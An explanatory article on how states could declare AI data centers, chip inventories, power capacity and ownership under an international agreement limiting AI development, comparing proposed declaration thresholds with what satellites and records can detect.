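# Declarations of AI compute: data centers, chip inventories and production capacity under an international agreement

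## What a declaration does in an AI agreement

In arms control, a declaration is a formal statement in which a state tells the other parties to an agreement, or a treaty body, about its holdings and activities that the agreement covers. States have declared battleships, missiles, nerve agent and uranium. An international agreement to limit AI development would need declarations of computing hardware, or "compute". Each state would declare where its AI data centers are, how many specialized processors they hold, how much power they draw and who owns them. A verification body, either an international organization or the other parties acting together, would receive and check these declarations.

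Most of the detailed thinking about such an agreement is recent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop large-scale AI training. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it under present conditions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, examines how rival states could check each other's use of AI chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), an Oxford-led report, compares five types of possible agreement and assesses which ones states could verify. The RAND and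 Oxford studies cover many rules short of a halt, such as mandatory safety tests, so the case for counting hardware does not depend on MIRI's view of the danger.

### Why hardware

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed mainly for the calculations that train and run AI models. Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts measure their capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a data-center chip introduced in 2022 that performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A data center is a building or campus that supplies computers with power, cooling and network connections. A cluster is a group of chips wired together closely enough to work on one job. A data center may contain several clusters, and many data centers contain no AI chips.

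Two quantities with nearly the same name cause a lot of confusion here. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast hardware works. Training compute, in plain FLOP, is the total amount of arithmetic that went into a model. The two are related as a pump's flow rate is to the volume of water it has moved:

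training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × time

A chip inventory shows how fast the listed hardware can compute. From this, a verifier can calculate an upper bound on how much training the hardware could have done since a given date, but not what it actually did. For example, 1,000 H100s running at half their rated speed together perform about 5 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, they reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose for any training run, in a little over three weeks. Sixteen H100s at the same efficiency need four years.

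The argument for basing an agreement on hardware starts with the scale of frontier training. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use of compute as thousands of AI chips working for several months. The chips are expensive (sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues), and few companies can make them. Buying, shipping, housing and powering them all leave traces. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy to another country in an afternoon, and nobody can count the copies afterwards. Algorithms are even harder to track, since a researcher can memorize one and carry it across a border. Harack and colleagues also conclude that states can place verifiable controls on compute more easily than on data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, because compute is a physical asset.

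MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier verification study by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommends tracking chips first, rather than data centers, because many data centers do not train AI and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. A verifier still needs addresses to go and count the chips, so in practice a declaration should list both the chips and the buildings that house them.

A serious weakness of declarations is that better algorithms steadily reduce the hardware needed for a given result. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a fixed level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 1,000 chips to train today would take about 37 in three years, over the same number of weeks. A list that covers every dangerous cluster one year will miss some the next unless the parties keep lowering the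 size at which clusters must be listed. For this reason, Scher and colleagues pair their hardware limits with a ban on some AI research, which they concede is controversial and normally a bad idea. Harack and colleagues also plan on the assumption that developers will be able to spread one training run over many distant sites with little loss of efficiency, which would make small data centers matter as well as giant ones.

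Neither problem makes counting pointless, in my reading of the literature's own numbers

, but both shorten the time for which any one list stays useful.

### From searching to checking

Without declarations, a government that wants to know how much compute a rival has must search the whole country. Harack and colleagues write that unilateral methods, such as satellites and intelligence services, can reveal the broad shape of a state's activities, including its investment in computing and power infrastructure. But every large building with its own substation is a possible data center, and most of them turn out to be something else.

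A declaration splits this search into two smaller jobs, checking the list and then looking for anything outside it. Baker and colleagues organize their account of verification around the same division. A verifier has to establish that the declared uses of compute follow the rules and that no undeclared uses exist. The second task means accounting for all activity at known data centers and ruling out hidden ones. Of all this work, only the search for hidden sites can begin without a list, and it goes faster with one because analysts can cross off every building the state has already explained.

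A declared list also changes what an accuser has to prove. Suppose a satellite picks up an unexplained cluster. If the agreement only forbids certain training runs, the accuser has to show what the chips were computing, which may be impossible from outside. If the agreement requires states to declare every cluster of that size, leaving this one off the list is itself a breach. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that an agreement can define a state's refusal to cooperate with verification as a procedural violation, whatever the reason for the refusal.

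A declaration is correct if the items it lists exist in the stated place and quantity, and complete if nothing is missing. Suppose a state declares ten data centers, and one of them holds 2,000 chips instead of the declared 6,000. Inspectors who visit three sites at random have a 30 percent chance of picking that one, and inspectors who visit all ten will certainly reach it. Now suppose that all ten entries are true but the state also runs an eleventh data center. Inspectors could visit the ten declared sites every month without finding it. Evidence of the eleventh has to come from somewhere else, such as trade records, electricity use, satellite images or an employee who reports it.

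The tools for checking the listed sites are fairly simple. According to MIRI, inspectors could start counting chips in data centers almost immediately with current technology, if states let them in. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and proposes that inspectors work on site alongside the staff. A chip could also confirm its rough location remotely by exchanging signals with several servers, because the delays show about how far it is from each one. However, MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the chip's secret key and fake its location.

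Some proposals would register only new chips, on the grounds that production is growing so fast that today's chips will soon be a small share of the total. Scher and colleagues reject this, arguing that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share. Running at half speed, 100,000 unmonitored H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in under six hours, however many newer chips were under inspection. They also doubt that voluntary registration would reassure anyone, since Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was holding chips back.

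### Borrowed terms and an old precedent

Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Under the standard agreement, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and accepts inspection. The Additional Protocol supplements this agreement by widening what the state must declare and where inspectors may go. One important difference is that comprehensive safeguards bind states that have given up nuclear weapons, while an AI agreement would have to begin with the two countries that lead in AI.

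A baseline declaration is the first full inventory that a state submits after joining. A periodic declaration updates it on a schedule, such as every 90 days or every year. If the baseline lists 40,000 chips, and the state then receives 5,000 and scraps 1,000, the next declaration should list 44,000. Inspectors can compare that figure with receipts and with the chips in the racks. However, if the state leaves 3,000 chips out of the baseline, they will also be missing from every later total, and inspectors can't detect the omission by checking the arithmetic.

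States exchanged inventories long before there were inspectors to check them. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Its text includes the baseline, a list of every capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) that each power could keep, with its tonnage. The list has 22 ships for the British Empire, 18 for the United States and ten for each of the others. A power that replaced a ship had to tell the others when it laid the new keel and give the new ship's tonnage and dimensions.

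The treaty provided for no inspections. A country could hardly leave a battleship out of its declaration, because the ship spent years in a shipyard and then sailed in public view. Tonnage was easier to misstate. The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons, and when the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British found that it was well over the limit. With AI hardware, omissions are harder to detect than misstatements. Inspectors can count the chips in a room they have entered, but a server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and fits in the back of a van, so it is easy to hide elsewhere.

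### The position in December 2026

No international agreement in force obliges states to declare their AI compute. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not require states to inventory their hardware.

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to statements from both sides reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for AI.

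Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither account mentions exchanging data on chips or data centers. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

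Bessent did discuss chips, but as something for the United States to withhold. He described the H200 as the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under license, and pointed to new limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centers. Those are national export controls, and they give China no information about American compute. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are expected to discuss tariffs.

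The incident channel may matter more for declarations than the military understanding does. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a communications link meant to lower the risk of war. The link later carried the routine notifications required by their missile treaties. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their full agreement does not yet exist, and they would also start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add the binding limits later.

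## What states would list: sites, chips, power and owners

The most concrete proposal for a declaration is one paragraph in the fifteen-article draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement, and either country could veto decisions of its technical arm, the Coalition Technical Body. States would send their declarations to this body, which would have to pass everything on unfiltered to both countries. Under Article V, every cluster above a low cut-off would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can reach. The Technical Body would oversee the tracking of new chips from the factory to such a facility (Article VI) and on-site checks of what the chips compute (Article VII). Other articles cover research, challenge inspections and disputes, and allow parties, as a last resort, to attack AI hardware to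 stop a violation. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its covered chips in that time.

Under Article V, a state registers the location, type and quantity of all AI chips in covered clusters, their serial numbers or other identifiers "where available", and their interconnects (the links between chips). The register has no entry for electric power or the chips' owners.

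Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketched a system of chip accounts in which each state would list its most advanced AI chips and its chip-making machines, and say where each one is, what its specifications are and which identifier it carries. A verifier could use the list of machines to estimate how many new chips should appear in later declarations. Baker offered the scheme to show that methods from nuclear arms control could be used to verify AI treaties, and did not recommend it as policy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a registry, updated with every sale, in which chip owners or data center operators report what they own and where it is.

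Baker and colleagues would have organizations declare which large clusters they own and, separately, what they use them for. Declarations of use would contain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code. These are an AI company's most valuable secrets, so a verifier would have to test them with technology that prevents copying. Declarations of ownership are less useful to a competitor, and Baker and colleagues treat this protection as optional for them.

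### Location and site plan

With an address, inspectors can find a building and analysts can match it with satellite images, but they learn little about the inside. Baker therefore borrows design information verification from nuclear safeguards, in which the operator declares the layout of a facility and the function of each room, and inspectors confirm both. If inspectors find chips in a room labeled as storage, that is a discrepancy. Without a plan, they can count only the racks the operator shows them, and they may not know about another hall behind the wall.

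Scher and colleagues include each site's location in their register but not a site plan, although they cite a precedent for both. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams under a classified agreement that accompanied START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

An address can also go out of date, because chips can be moved by truck. One remedy is a remote check that estimates a chip's location from signal delay. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how the US export control office could periodically ask exporters or users to run such a check. The estimate is imprecise, so the check could reveal that chips had left the country but not that they had moved a short distance. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on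 exported advanced AI chips.

### Type, count and serial number

A count of chips is of little use without their type, because chips differ in performance. Scher and colleagues convert between types with a score called Total Processing Performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840, so a chip that scores 31,680 counts as two H100-equivalents. The score leaves out memory, which also matters for training, though Scher and colleagues consider it less important than speed. It is still better for a state to declare the exact chip model, because the verifier can then look up the memory and recalculate the scores if the parties change the formula.

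A chip count can be misleading if an operator leaves out broken or stored chips and later repairs or installs them. The draft agreement therefore treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until the Technical Body certifies that they have been destroyed.

Serial numbers let inspectors check individual chips, not just the total. Without them, a state could show inspectors the same 5,000 chips in two cities a week apart. Baker proposes that inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask the operator to produce those chips. If the register lists 10,000 chips at a site and 500 of them have gone elsewhere, a sample of 45 numbers gives inspectors about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip.

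A sample drawn from the register can't reveal chips that are on site but not listed. To find those, inspectors have to count the chips in a room, read the serial numbers off some of them, and check both against the register.

The words "where available" weaken the draft register, since a state could claim that many of its chips have no usable identifier. Baker would require every cutting-edge AI chip to have a unique identifier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a registry that tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction as feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen facilities made advanced chips in 2023.

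### Interconnect

Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model for users (inference) takes far less traffic between chips. A thousand chips on a fast network can therefore train models that a thousand chips in separate offices can't, so the interconnect field records how the chips are connected.

The draft by Scher and colleagues treats chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work jointly on a task. Internet connections outside data centers are slower than that, so the threshold should not affect ordinary users. Three servers in the same building, each with eight H100s, count as a covered cluster even if no cable connects them.

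A record of the network would also help enforce limits on the connections between groups of chips, which Scher and Thiergart consider promising. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but an outside connection only fast enough to carry the text a model produces. The group could then serve users but could not efficiently join a larger training run.

The interconnect field is easy to falsify, because technicians can recable a hall after inspectors leave. It also becomes less informative as developers learn to train over slower links. Scher and Thiergart describe a state that spreads 100,000 H100s over 20 sites, with 5,000 at each. They argue that a government determined to break the agreement could afford this even if it made training 30 percent more expensive. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the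 same inefficiency. Because a dispersed cluster needs more hardware than a compact one, a cheating state would have to find more unregistered chips, which is hard if the registry covers most of the world's supply. If both are right, a complete count of chips becomes more important as distributed training improves.

### Power as a cross-check

None of these designs has a field for a site's power supply. Scher and colleagues come closest. In an early stage of their plan, the United States and China would confidentially exchange the "locations and capacities" of data centers every year, but they don't specify whether capacity means chips or megawatts.

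The omission follows from a decision to count chips rather than data centers or electricity. Baker and colleagues point out that electricity has too many other uses for a verifier to track it all. Scher and Thiergart add that a dangerous cluster may be too small to stand out. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 MW. A state could also generate the power itself. The US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each able to produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

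These are good reasons not to rely on electricity to find secret sites, but much weaker reasons to leave power out of the entries for declared sites. The state would only have to report a few more numbers, and other governments could partly check them because transmission lines and substations are visible from space.

An H100 draws 700 watts, and a common rule of thumb is 1 kilowatt once its share of the server and cooling is included. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses this ratio when it equates 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, a 100 MW site can run roughly 100,000 H100s. If a state declares a 100 MW site with 40,000 H100s, the site in theory has power for 60,000 more, but the actual number depends heavily on what the site uses its electricity for.

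| What the 100 MW supplies | H100-equivalents it can run |
|---|---|
| H100s at 1 kW each | 100,000 |
| H100s at 1.2 kW each, as in the estimate by Scher and Thiergart | about 83,000 |
| Chips two years newer, with 1.6 times the performance per watt each year | about 256,000 |
| H100s at 1 kW each, plus 40 MW of ordinary servers | 60,000 |
| H100s at 1 kW each, in a half-equipped building | 50,000 |

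Newer chips raise the limit by 1.6 times a year, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. A verifier who kept using the H100 ratio for two years would therefore set the limit at less than half its true level. Declaring the chip type helps, since each model has its own power rating, but it can't help with hidden chips of a newer type.

Spare capacity is a common and innocent explanation for a gap between a site's power capacity and its declared chips. A company may secure its full grid connection long before it fills the halls. Metered electricity use would not establish the number of chips either, because a load of 50 MW could come from 50,000 busy chips or from 100,000 with half switched off.

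A state could also use non-AI load as a plausible excuse. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of the power used in data centers went to work other than AI. If the state in the example says that 60 MW goes to ordinary servers, someone has to inspect them in person. The draft agreement would make this easier by having parties avoid housing AI chips with other computers in declared facilities.

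The check is therefore much better at catching declarations that list too many chips for a site's power than those that list too few. If a state declares 150,000 H100s at a 100 MW site, either the count or the power figure is almost certainly wrong, unless many of the chips are switched off. If it declares 40,000, inspectors have a reason to ask questions, but not proof that either figure is wrong.

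The power entry should list the grid connection, on-site generation and cooling separately. A site with a 100 MW grid connection and 60 MW of gas turbines running alongside it could support about 160,000 H100-equivalents. Backup diesel generators, which start only when the grid fails, add nothing to that total, so a single combined figure would not show how many chips the site could run. Cooling sets a second limit, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Cooling equipment is also hard to disguise, and according to Koopmanschap and Barten, it is the main feature that distinguishes data centers from other buildings in satellite images.

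### Owner, operator, tenant and user

Several parties may have a stake in the same chip. The owner holds legal title, the operator runs the data center, a tenant rents computing capacity, and the final user, who may be a customer of the tenant, decides what the chip computes.

Ownership is in some ways easier to establish than location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only about three million, or 15 percent of the total. Epoch looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so governments could do better. Even so, sales records identify buyers more reliably than buildings, and a register without owners is hard to compare with those records. In an appendix on finding existing chips, Scher and colleagues themselves propose checking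 owners' reports against the sales records of manufacturers and distributors. Adding the owner's name to their register would be easy and valuable.

The legal owner could be a subsidiary, or a company that exists only to borrow money against the chips, so the entry should also name the parent company.

Far fewer proposals cover tenants and users. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and found a registry of chip locations in seven of them. Only two would require companies that rent out compute to check who their customers are. A cloud provider's customers can change from hour to hour, so a periodic list would soon be out of date. The provider could instead declare its long-term tenants and keep records of other customers for inspectors.

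Reporting duties can also help assign blame. Baker and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider or host government should normally notice a violation on its own premises before an international verifier does. If it reports the violation, suspicion falls on the customer. If it stays silent, the verifier can take that as a sign of complicity.

### Chips in one country, owners in another

Suppose a company from country A owns 20,000 chips in a data center in country B, and a developer from country C rents all of them. A territorial rule would require country B to declare the chips because they are on its soil, while an ownership rule would require country A to declare them because its company owns them, even though they are abroad.

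| Rule in use | A declares | B declares | C declares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states report by territory | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| All states report by ownership | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| A reports by ownership, B and C by territory | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| A reports by territory, B and C by ownership | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either rule gives the right total if every state follows it. If states follow different rules, they can count the same chips twice or miss them, and each can still say that it reported honestly. Baker avoids the problem by referring to chips "in the state's territory". The register of Scher and colleagues covers clusters "within their jurisdiction", which is less clear because governments often claim jurisdiction over what their companies do abroad. A final treaty would need to specify which meaning applies.

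Territory is the better basis for inspections because B controls access to the building and can examine its electricity supply. But under a territorial rule, the chips go undeclared if B has not joined the agreement, even if A and C have. An ownership rule has the same weakness if A has not joined. Baker and colleagues want commitments from every state that hosts large amounts of AI compute, since a host outside the agreement could rent its chips to a state inside it.

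Neither rule records C, whose developer uses the chips. The draft agreement would allow a developer from a non-party to rent chips inside a party, on the grounds that inspectors would be monitoring those chips anyway. Scher and colleagues mention that the parties could go further and ban such rentals.

In one workable arrangement, B would make the declaration that counts towards the total, while A and C would separately report the chips that their companies own or rent abroad. The verification body could match the three reports by serial number. If B were not a party, the verification body would at least learn from A and C that the chips existed.

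### Military and intelligence computing

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use large computers, some of which contain AI chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not exempt these computers from the register, but it allows lighter monitoring of sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect some agencies to want no monitoring at all, including of machines that exceed the size limit but have nothing to do with AI. They also concede that treating sites differently could weaken support for the agreement if parties see it as unfair.

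Harack and colleagues designed their verification proposals on the pessimistic assumption that a treaty might have to govern even very sensitive uses of AI, including military ones. They advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A state that puts its AI chips in a separate building can admit inspectors there without letting them into the rest of a military base.

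Scher and Thiergart note that a duty to declare every data center above, say, 5 MW would include sites that run classified government networks. Requiring states to declare only sites with AI chips would avoid part of this problem, because a signals agency would not have to declare a site where it stores intercepted messages only on ordinary servers.

If military sites that hold AI chips were fully exempt, a government could take any cluster off the register by transferring it to its defense ministry. A narrower exemption would let a state declare the total number and type of its military chips without their addresses, some of which it will want to keep secret. Similarly, under nuclear safeguards, a state may withdraw nuclear material from IAEA inspection for a permitted military use, such as fuel for submarine reactors, but it must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition.

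A military can declare how many chips it has without saying where they are, and the total can still be checked against sales records. If suppliers' records show that 500,000 chips entered a country and the civilian entries list 450,000, a military total of 50,000 accounts for the rest. Scher and colleagues think this comparison would work fairly well, since even classified programs probably bought their chips through channels that leave records. But it would not show how the military used the chips.

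## How large a cluster must be before it is declared

Many home computers contain a chip that can train a small AI model, and a treaty body would not want a declaration for every one. An agreement therefore needs a declaration threshold, the size above which a state must declare a cluster. Published proposals range from 16 H100-equivalents, which fit in a single rack, to about 1,000. Satellites can reliably find only sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more.

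### Choosing a unit

The simplest threshold is a number of chips, but the same number allows more undeclared computing power whenever a faster chip comes out. Sixteen of Nvidia's B200s, the generation after the H100, compute about as fast as 36 H100s.

A threshold in operations per second avoids this problem, but the number of chips needed to reach it depends on the length of the numbers used in those operations. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so it takes about 100 H100s to reach a threshold of 10^17 operations per second if the treaty counts 16-bit operations, and about 50 if it counts 8-bit ones.

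Total Processing Performance (TPP), the score that Scher and colleagues use to compare chips, removes the ambiguity. The full formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip performs per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. An H100's TPP is 15,840 with either 16-bit numbers (2 × 495 × 16) or 8-bit numbers (2 × 990 × 8). A treaty could equally use H100-equivalents, which are TPP divided by 15,840.

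Megawatts are easier to estimate from outside, but each one supports more computing as chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a profile of one Nebraska data center, the site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW and will have 904,000 on 395 MW in late 2028. The number per megawatt will rise from about 840 to 2,300. A 10 MW threshold would exempt sites of up to 8,400 H100-equivalents at the first ratio and 23,000 at the second. It makes more sense to set the threshold in TPP and use megawatts only to look for sites that break the rule.

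### The covered chip cluster

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require states to declare every "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips that together exceed 16 H100-equivalents (253,440 TPP). Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together. Two standard servers with eight H100s each total exactly 16 H100-equivalents and would not have to be declared, while a single server with eight B200s totals about 18 and would.

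Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, owners had to report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. (A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 kept the speed threshold but raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second.) An owner could have avoided reporting under the order by using slower cables, whereas under the draft agreement slower cables make no difference if the chips share a building.

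The draft doesn't define "the same place", though. Two buildings on opposite sides of a road, with only a slow link between them, might count as one cluster or two. If they are treated as separate places, the answer depends on whether their chips work together, which nobody can see from outside the buildings.

### The proposals on one scale

Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical thresholds in only four of the eight proposals they compared, and one of those proposals limits only the size of training runs. The other three are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), from the campaign group ControlAI, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The last two each require a license for computing above one level and prohibit it above a higher level. A government can't license a cluster it doesn't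 know about, so the lower level works as a declaration threshold.

| Level | Operations per second | H100-equivalents | Power at 1 kW each | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered chip cluster | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | 16 kW | 2 years |
| Miotti and colleagues, license | 10^17 | about 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days |
| Aguirre, license | 10^18 | about 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days |
| Miotti and colleagues, ban | 10^19 | about 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours |
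| Aguirre, ban | 10^20 | about 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours |

The conversion to H100-equivalents assumes 16-bit operations. The last column assumes that the chips train with 8-bit numbers at half their rated speed. The revoked executive order's threshold would be in the bottom row, so the order would not have covered a site with 90,000 H100s.

### Why 16

Scher and colleagues derive their number from two limits on training. A run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and a run above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Sixteen H100s working with 8-bit numbers at half speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They reach 10^22 FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10^24 FLOP in two years. (The four years given earlier for the same cluster assumed 16-bit numbers, which take twice as long.)

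The owner of an undeclared cluster could therefore break the lower limit in just over a week. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. To break the upper limit, the owner would have to keep the cluster running for two years without anyone noticing.

They also wanted to leave ordinary people alone, and very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips. They didn't go lower because small clusters are hard to find. They expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 to be probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult. They concede that even a threshold of 16 chips will be hard to enforce, and that the parties may still have to lower it to 8.

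A threshold of 16 H100s is arguably stricter than it needs to be. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download since January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and has not caused a catastrophe. Sixteen H100s would need eight years to repeat that run. Raising the threshold to 64 would spare many small laboratories from declaring, and 64 H100s would still need two years. Scher and colleagues would answer that they want a safety margin, because the same amount of computing will produce a more capable model later.

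Their institute, MIRI, warns in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that a limit set too low would sacrifice a huge amount of value. The warning is about limits on training, and having to declare a cluster would be much less of a burden. But in this draft a covered cluster must also be in a facility that inspectors can enter and monitor, and the owners of small clusters may have to move their chips to a larger site. A university department with 24 H100s might have to ship them to someone else's data center and log in remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too onerous, since cloud customers already work that way.

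A low threshold would also give inspectors many more sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, the power that 100 H100s need. These figures include data centers with no AI chips, so fewer would have to be declared. The IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. A threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would probably give an inspectorate a similar workload, while a threshold of 100 could mean many times more sites. To limit the number of sites, the draft would have small clusters moved together, and the Coalition Technical Body could order a state to merge its sites further.

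### What can be found from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders' detection of data centers mostly works down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, and gets much worse below that.

Large clusters are easier to spot than small ones mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square meters but must remove 10 MW of heat, usually with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a tower on a building this small stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container whose air-conditioning units look like those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

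The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes from a test of Joshua Clymer's (2025) computer program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. The program identified every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A program that could spot half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the point at which detection fails could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

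Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, so even after finding a data center, someone would have to go inside to check for AI chips.

Electricity records have similar limits. A utility can see a constant 10 MW load, but smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also have constant loads, as do the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that rough measurements of energy use may reveal only large violations.

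All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Wasil and colleagues list ways to hide one, such as building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or putting the data center inside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out completely, although hiding the larger size would be difficult. As an upper limit, they use the number of untraced chips in the world, which they estimate at around a million.

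### The gap

With a declaration threshold of 16 H100s and a satellite detection limit of about 10,000, a state could leave out a cluster 625 times the size of the smallest one it must declare and have a fair chance of avoiding detection. A hidden site with just under 10,000 H100s would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 17 minutes and 10^24 FLOP, the draft's ceiling, in a little over a day. In a year it could reach 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 300 times that ceiling.

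The gap is narrower in the other proposals, about 100 times for Miotti and colleagues' licensing level and ten times for Aguirre's. The bans in these proposals are much easier to check from outside. Miotti and colleagues would ban computing above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the size at which satellites become useful, and Aguirre's limit is ten times higher.

Raising the declaration threshold to 10,000 as well would mean that states only promise what others can check, but it would also let a state legally build a hundred undeclared sites with 9,000 H100s each, a total of 900,000. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left a similar gap by excluding underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect, and the nuclear powers went on testing underground for decades. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a warning from Epoch AI, which searches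 for data centers, that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI compute.

Under a threshold of 16, each of those hundred sites would be a violation, and a single employee with a photograph of the server hall could expose it. For finding clusters of 100 H100-equivalents, Scher and colleagues rate satellites and power monitoring as useless to foreign verifiers, but sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers as very useful. The case for a low threshold therefore depends on the quality of chip records and people's willingness to report violations.

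### Splitting, better algorithms and better chips

An owner can stay below a threshold by dividing the chips. A state could put 10,000 H100s at 625 separate addresses, 16 at each, without creating a covered cluster, as long as the groups did not work together. The draft forbids states from breaking up clusters or rotating chips between sites to avoid the rules. This ban would be hard to enforce, because each group would draw only about 16 kW and so be hard to detect.

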